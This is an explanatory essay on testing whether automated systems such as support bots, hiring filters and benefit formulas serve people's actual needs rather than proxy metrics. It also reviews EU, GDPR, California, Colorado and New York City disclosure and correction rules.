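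A random sample can make a cheaper measure more trustworthy. Suppose a language model reads all 10,000 transcripts and judges that 20% of the problems were unsolved. Among the 400 sampled contacts it says 19%, while the customers say 31%. The model is too optimistic by 12 points, so the corrected estimate for all the contacts is

20% + (31% − 19%) = 32%.

The accuracy of this method, called prediction-powered inference, depends on how representative the sample is. When Darmon and colleagues applied the method to one of their scam measures without first reweighting the experts' sample, they got 10.7%, more than three times their best estimate.

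### Let some rejected cases through

Following up rejected cases works as a test if the person's need shows up later, as it does when an insurer refuses treatment. It doesn't work for hiring, because an employer sees job performance only for the applicants it hires, a problem known as selective labels. To test the system, the employer has to let through some applicants it would have rejected.

An employer whose software rejected 5,000 applicants could pick 200 of them at random and interview them alongside the applicants who passed, without telling the interviewers which were which. If 24 of the 200 are good enough for an offer, that is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.5% to 16.5%, so the software probably rejected between 375 and 825 suitable people. The employer should compare the 12% with the share of suitable people among the applicants who passed. If that share is 13%, the software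 is reducing the number of applicants but doing little to select the suitable ones.

Only the organisation that controls the system can run this test, and the burden varies by setting. An extra interview takes an hour, but giving one patient a place on a nursing programme denies it to another. A hospital should therefore probably limit the lottery to patients near the cut-off, although the results would then provide little evidence about people far below it.

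### Compare with people served without the system

A company that introduces a bot region by region has a comparison group until the bot reaches every region. If it assigns the regions or customers at random, a difference in results is good evidence of the bot's effect. A before-and-after comparison is much weaker, since staffing and demand may have changed at the same time.

Comparisons need larger samples than most people expect. Suppose 31% of 400 customers who used the bot have an unsolved problem, against 25% of 400 who dealt with staff. The 95% confidence interval for that six-point difference runs from just below zero to about 12 points, so the bot might have made no difference. With 1,600 people in each group, the interval would be about three to nine points.

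This test shows whether people are worse off than they would have been without the system, but not whether the system is designed to meet their needs. If staff were also under pressure to finish calls quickly, both groups could have done equally badly, and the test would not detect a problem with the bot.

### Tests for outsiders

A journalist can call the phone company with a problem that has a known answer, as Senator Warren's staff did when they tested the Social Security line. Callers should phone at random times, follow a script, and agree beforehand how long to hold. They can measure waits and wrong answers. They usually can't test whether the company fixes a bill, because they have no bill to fix. Someone whose job is to hold will also be more patient than a customer on her lunch break.

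Matched applications can test whether a hiring filter responds to something irrelevant. A researcher sends pairs of applications that describe the same experience, but one in each pair copies its wording from the job advertisement. Suppose the researcher sends 300 pairs. In 40 of them only the copied version gets a reply, and in 15 only the plain version does. If wording made no difference, those 55 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The employer is then rewarding a style of writing, though the researcher can't tell whether software or a recruiter is responsible. Fake applications waste recruiters' time and may break a website's terms or the law, so a researcher should get advice first.

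Complaint records are often the only evidence an outsider can get in bulk. They are useful for finding out how a system fails, and the details can go into the need profile or the test callers' script. They can't show how often it fails, because most people who give up don't complain.

### Check the metric itself

The tests so far measure how people fared. An auditor can also check whether the organisation's metric measures what it is named for. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach set out one check of reliability and seven of construct validity. The table applies them to the phone company's count of "resolved" contacts, which includes every chat that closed without a transfer to staff.

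| Check | Question | The "resolved" count |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if nothing has changed? | Not if it jumps when the company shortens the time before a silent chat closes |
| Face validity | Do the figures look plausible? | Not if they show 95% of billing disputes resolved by a bot that can't give refunds |
| Content validity | Does it capture the whole concept and nothing else? | No, it ignores whether the money came back |
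| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be sound? | No, the follow-up found 69% of these contacts resolved, not 100% |
| Discriminant validity | Does it vary with something else? | Yes, it rises when staff are harder to reach |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Only if "resolved" customers complain and cancel less than others |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already have good reason to believe? | Possibly, if it is lower for disputes than for parcel tracking |
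| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A vendor paid by this count gains when customers give up |

Jacobs and Wallach show that a check as simple as comparing a person's scores from one year to the next can be revealing. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

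Convergent validity is the easiest check to get wrong. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a score for predicting reoffending will probably agree with other scores that also rely on arrests, and that this agreement proves very little. Similarly, the phone company's "resolved" count will match its containment rate almost perfectly, because both count the same closed chats. The "resolved" count has to be compared with a sound measure, such as the 400 interviews.

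Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so there is no pass mark. The "resolved" count might be good enough for deciding how many staff to put on the evening shift and still be a bad basis for paying the vendor.

If a language model decides which chats count as resolved, its judgments need checking too. A model that treats "thanks, bye" as a sign of success will misjudge a chat in which the customer politely gave up. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

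### Look for people who never got in touch

None of these tests will find a customer who saw the second $60 charge, remembered the last time she had used the bot, and decided not to contact the company, because she isn't among the 10,000 closed contacts and hasn't complained.

The phone company could find her, because its billing system records every double charge, reported or not. If it finds 500 double-charged customers and only 300 of them got in touch, the follow-up sample has missed two-fifths of the people affected. Other deployers would have to look outside their own records. A home-care programme could ask doctors or local charities about people who qualify but never applied. An employer can count how many people opened a long application form and closed it again, and at which question, but it has very little chance of tracing them.

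### Keep the new measure from becoming the next target

If a company learns that 31% of its closed contacts were unresolved, it may start paying managers to reduce that rate. The rate is a better target than containment, but managers can game it too. If they know that the auditor calls after seven days, they could give customers with disputes a temporary credit that expires after thirty. New York City's proposed count of customers who return within 72 hours has the same weakness.

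The auditor can make this harder by varying the date of the call and not telling the company which customers are in the sample. The sample also has to stay separate from the data the company uses to improve the bot. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on testing substitute datasets, formally requires this separation. Researchers must register the design before they see the results, and they can't use the data that tuned a proxy as evidence that it works. If the phone company retrains its bot on the 400 interviews, it needs 400 new ones to find out whether the bot has improved.

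A metric can also become less reliable without anybody gaming it. *PROXIMA* (2026), which deals with proxies in online experiments, recommends monitoring them over time because users and products change, and separately checking groups where a proxy is known to be fragile. For the phone company, that would mean drawing a fresh sample every few months, with enough billing disputes to assess them separately.

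## What must be disclosed, and how a person gets a correction

A phone company that finds 31% of its closed contacts were unresolved can usually keep that figure private. The woman with the double charge would need a rule requiring someone to tell her what the company's bot is optimised for. Laws in Europe and the United States require companies to disclose a good deal about automated decisions, but hardly any require them to say what a system is optimised for.

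### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that filters job applications and software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. (A formula like the one in Arkansas might escape, because the Act's definition of AI probably leaves out fixed rules that people wrote by hand.)

The vendor of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists "what the system is designed to optimise for" among the required contents. The vendor must also give reasons for its key design choices and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. If a hiring tool predicts which applicants recruiters would have picked in the past, its vendor would have to document and justify that.

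A rejected applicant has no right to read this technical documentation. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* describes it as information for national authorities and deployers. The deployer must tell affected people much less. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, it must tell them the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions it makes and that they have a right to an explanation. An employer could truthfully give the purpose as "evaluating candidates" without saying what the score predicts.

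The legal definition of intended purpose may still help a regulator. Under the amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes what the vendor says in its promotional material, and its performance means its ability to achieve that purpose. So if a vendor advertises that its system finds the most capable candidates, a regulator could argue that the system performs poorly if it only predicts recruiters' past choices, however accurately.

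The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to an explanation when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the answer must enable people to challenge the decision. But an employer might reply, "Our software ranked you 21st and we read the top 20." That clearly explains the software's role, but it doesn't tell the bookkeeper what the ranking was based on.

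Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies only to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and certain lenders and insurers. They must identify who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints, then send the results to a regulator. A careful assessor could treat the gap between the institution's metric and the person's need as a risk of harm, but nothing on the list requires it.

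Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, partly because too few technical standards were ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring filter in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the Act's documentation requirements ever applying to it.

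The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems may also limit the right. An applicant who asks for an explanation today can therefore expect a dispute over whether she is entitled to one.

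Customer-service bots and chat assistants mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk list. The Act's separate transparency duties, including rules on informing users, began in August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As with New York's proposed notice, a customer can expect to learn that she is talking to a machine, but not how the company judges the conversation.

### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

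The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older and already in force, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what must be disclosed about an automated assessment in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

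For the bookkeeper, such an explanation might be, "Without the three-year gap, you would have ranked 9th." She would then know that she missed out on an interview because of the years she spent caring for her father. She still wouldn't know whether the software penalised the gap because people with gaps keep worse accounts or because past recruiters disliked gaps. Her lawyer could argue that nobody can understand a score without knowing what it predicts, so the "principles actually applied" must include the target variable. That argument seems sound, but the court did not have to rule on it.

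Institutions can also easily avoid the right by giving a human some part in the decision. The earlier Schufa judgment (2023) made this harder by treating a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a hiring score.

### California and Colorado

Both states have rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them.

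California's rules come closer to requiring disclosure of the target. On request, a business must tell a person the system's specific purpose, the parameters that generated the output, the output itself and how the business used it. A parameter list might show that similarity to current employees strongly influenced the output. But a business could still describe the purpose as "ranking applicants", and Zweifel-Keegan doesn't mention any duty to name the target variable.

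The rules cover a business only if it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, processes personal information about at least 100,000 consumers or households, or makes most of its revenue from selling or sharing such information. They also apply only if software decides without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves the software's list without opening an application would not meet that test.

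California also requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it. One exemption covers hiring tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The requirement that the tool work is unusual because it concerns construct validity, and it gives an employer that wants the exemption a reason to find out whether its tool measures ability.

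Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, never put it into effect, and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. It also covers insurance and essential government services, which California's rules leave out. It applies to software that has more than a trivial influence on a decision.

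Colorado's new AI law requires vendors to tell deployers about a system's intended uses and known limitations, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Deployers must give people a general notice that they use such a system. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language and to tell the person how to request a human review. A home-care recipient whose hours fell would probably qualify, since the law counts a material reduction in access to a service as an adverse outcome.

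She could also have wrong facts corrected, such as a record that she can walk when she can't, but the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores. To challenge the formula itself, she would have to rely on the human review.

Colorado residents can't sue under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 an organisation has 60 days to fix a violation unless the violation was knowing or repeated. In October, the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least a year's delay. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise of leniency doesn't bind the office and that nobody has calculated what compliance would cost. These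 complaints about the timetable are reasonable, but they don't show that an explanation after a refusal is a bad idea.

### What New York City's hiring audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the numerical results is public. The law doesn't require employers to explain the tool's decisions.

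The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for bookkeeping jobs, and the tool selects 100 men and 60 women. The rates are 25% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20/25, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, though many employers use 0.8 because of an old federal guideline.

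None of these calculations uses information about who can do the job. If a quarter of each group, 100 men and 75 women, are good bookkeepers, a perfect tool would select exactly those 175 people and have an impact ratio of 1. A lottery that picked a quarter of each group would also have a ratio of 1, so the audit could not distinguish it from the perfect tool, even though only about 44 of the 175 people it picked would be good bookkeepers.

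At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must also tell candidates that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A candidate might learn that the tool uses her work history, but not what it uses that history to predict.

Enforcement has been weak even for what the law does cover. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also proposed the customer-service rule. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools did not reach the department.

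The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer used.

The table compares what the rules require on the narrow question of the optimisation target.

| Rule | Must anyone state the target? | Who gets that information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes | Regulators and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
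| EU AI Act, explanation | No | Nobody | Formally in force, practical effect doubtful |
| GDPR | Arguably | The affected person, on request | In force |
| California | Only if "specific purpose" includes it | The affected person, on request | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Not explicitly | Nobody | From 1 January 2027 |
| Local Law 144 | No | Nobody | In force, weakly enforced |

### What vendors write when a government asks

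Requiring a vendor to describe its system doesn't guarantee a useful description. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the FactSheet, a form that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public-sector organisations, wrote the form, which has 23 open-ended questions on matters such as the system's purpose, training data and performance.

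The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers used a published guide to score the forms independently from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial information), then settled their disagreements.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a figure. Other vendors gave a figure but didn't say what data they had tested on, as with "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

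The vendor came close to putting a substitution in writing when it answered a question about performance by reporting a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That reduction matters to a manager with too few staff, but the people described in the reports need them to be accurate, which the figure doesn't measure.

The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors treated the forms partly as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry. They also worried that competitors could get the details through public records requests. Some couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it. A few officials also wanted less detail, including one who cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

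The companies in this study volunteered to fill in the form, so the average vendor may well be less forthcoming. The scores also measure how much a vendor wrote, not whether it was true. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is a good way to start a conversation with a vendor but a poor basis for judging quality, and that judging quality requires independent audits, pilots or tests. They think compulsory reporting may have similar problems, which is a reason not to expect too much from the AI Act's technical documentation.

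The wording of the questions probably matters too. An open question about performance lets a vendor choose its own measure. Local Law 144 prescribes the calculation, which makes the figures comparable, but those figures leave out qualifications. A better question would combine the two approaches by asking for a specific figure about the need: "Of the people your system handled last quarter, what share got what they came for, and how do you know?"

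When the deployer is a government agency, courts could also demand better records. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use in an official action. The dossier would document the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If a change to the model effectively changed the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Judges would defer to an agency that had audited its system properly.

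Such a dossier would be a good place to record how officials chose the settings that involve a value judgement. In home care, these include the number of hours for each category and whether an assessor may override the result. If the dossier recorded who set a category at 24 hours, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, a recipient's lawyer could see whether the figure came from a study of need or from the budget. The proposal is untested, and an agency could fill a dossier with vague statements as easily as vendors filled in the FactSheets.

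### A disclosure in six lines

A person with a problem to solve won't read the 23 answers from the earlier examples. The phone company could put the important facts on one screen before the chat begins.

| | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| The need | If we charged you wrongly, you need the money back within a week without having to ask twice. |
| The metric | We judge this assistant by how many chats end without a member of staff. |
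| The known gap | We followed up 400 of those chats. In 31% of them, the customer's problem was still unsolved. |
| Who is paid on the metric | Our supplier earns $0.99 for each chat that ends without staff, even if you give up. |
| Reaching a person | Type "agent" at any time. The wait is now about 12 minutes. |
| Getting a correction | If the money isn't back in seven days, reply to this message. Someone who can issue refunds will answer within two working days. |

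The third and fourth lines are useful partly because no company would like publishing them. A manager who has to approve the words "even if you give up" may renegotiate the contract before publishing them.

The third line is also the hardest to fill in, because it requires a follow-up study. A company that hasn't done one should have to write "We have not checked", which is informative in itself. An employer could write, "We have never interviewed anyone our software rejected, so we don't know how many could do the job."

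The wording would need testing with customers. Some may read the 31% and ask for a person straight away, including people whose problem the bot could have solved in a minute. Giving separate figures for each type of problem would help, since someone tracking a parcel has little reason to avoid the bot.

### Corrections, from one decision to the whole system

Somebody who learns of a substitution can seek corrections of very different sizes.

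| What changes | Who can start it | What they need to show |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | The affected person or her representative | That the result is wrong in her case |
| The metric | The deployer or vendor, perhaps under pressure from a regulator | A gap between metric and need across many people |
| The contract | The deployer, or the legislature for public contracts | That the vendor earns money when the need goes unmet |
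| Use of the system | The deployer, a court, a regulator or a legislature | A breach of the law, or that people do better without it |

Changing a single decision is the quickest correction and needs the least evidence. The woman who was charged twice only has to show her bill. This correction works if the reviewer can change the result and judges it against her need. A reviewer who checks only whether the software followed its own rules will usually confirm the decision, because in a substitution the software has followed them.

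Individual corrections also leave out everyone who doesn't ask for one. Of the phone company's 10,000 closed contacts, about 3,100 were unresolved. If a tenth of those customers complain and all of their complaints succeed, the company fixes 310 problems and leaves 2,790. If it instead changes what it optimises and cuts the unresolved share from 31% to 25%, it helps 600 people a month, most of whom would never have complained.

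An affected person can rarely get the metric changed by herself, because she has only her own case. She needs an auditor, a journalist or a regulator who can compare many cases. For the patient-ranking software, such a comparison led its maker and the researchers to give the model a new target, which removed most of the measured racial gap in illness. The deployer also has to remove the old metric from its managers' dashboards, or they may keep managing by it.

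A new metric may not last if the vendor still earns money from the old one. In the earlier example, the company hid the button for reaching staff, and its bot then contained 800 contacts and solved 460. At $0.99 per contained contact, the vendor earns $792. The company could instead pay $1.72 per problem that a follow-up confirms as solved, for about the same total. The vendor would gain nothing from customers who give up, and it would earn $946 if it improved the bot enough to solve 550. An outsider has to see the contract to argue for such a change. People can sometimes get a government deployer's contract through a public records request, but a phone company's customers have no similar way to get one.

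Stopping the system is the most drastic correction, but it doesn't always require the most evidence about what people need. The Arkansas courts blocked the home-care formula because the department had probably broken the procedure for making rules, so nobody had to prove how many hours of care anyone required. Without such a breach, the case for stopping a system depends on what would replace it. An employer that switched off its filter might go back to recruiters who spend half a minute on each CV, and the bookkeeper could be no better off.

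The smallest correction that removes the cause is usually the best place to start. If one customer's refund failed because of a typing error, the company should fix her bill. If billing disputes fail every month because the bot can't issue refunds and the vendor is paid anyway, fixing individual bills won't prevent the next month's failures.

### Trade secrets, gaming and unread notices

Vendors object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. One vendor that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed wouldn't put its methods on a public form, because "that's our edge". This is a fair reason to keep source code, prompts and training techniques private, but a much weaker reason to conceal the target. A competitor who learns that a score predicts next year's medical costs still has to build a model that predicts them. If the target itself is an unusual invention, the vendor can show the details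 to a regulator and give the public a plain description. Similarly, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Another objection, that people will game a metric once they know it, doesn't apply in most of these cases because the affected person has no way to do so. A caller can't lower the Social Security line's average speed of answer, and a patient who learns that her hospital ranks people by cost is unlikely to incur extra medical bills to get a nurse. The vendor or deployer, which already knows the metric, is much better placed to manipulate it.

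Hiring is the difficult case because applicants write their own CVs. If an employer announces that its software rewards matching words, applicants will copy the advertisement, but many already do so on the advice of friends and career websites. Secrecy therefore mainly disadvantages people who haven't heard that advice. An employer can disclose what its score predicts without publishing the weight of each word. If the score still becomes unreliable once applicants know what it predicts, it was probably measuring how they write.

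The strongest of the three objections is that nobody reads notices. Most people skip terms and conditions, and they could click past a six-line notice too. It helps to give people the information when they have a reason to read it, as Colorado does by requiring the detailed explanation after an adverse decision. The phone company could likewise repeat the last two lines of the notice when a chat ends without a refund.

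A notice can also help people who never read it. Journalists, unions and consumer groups can compare companies' notices, and a regulator can check whether the notices are true. A false statement about what a system optimises is much easier to challenge than silence. In the UnitedHealth case, for example, the surviving claims depend on a written promise that clinical staff would make the decisions.

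Someone on a state home-care programme can't go elsewhere, so the last line of the notice matters most to her. She has to be able to use it to reach an official who can give her more hours.
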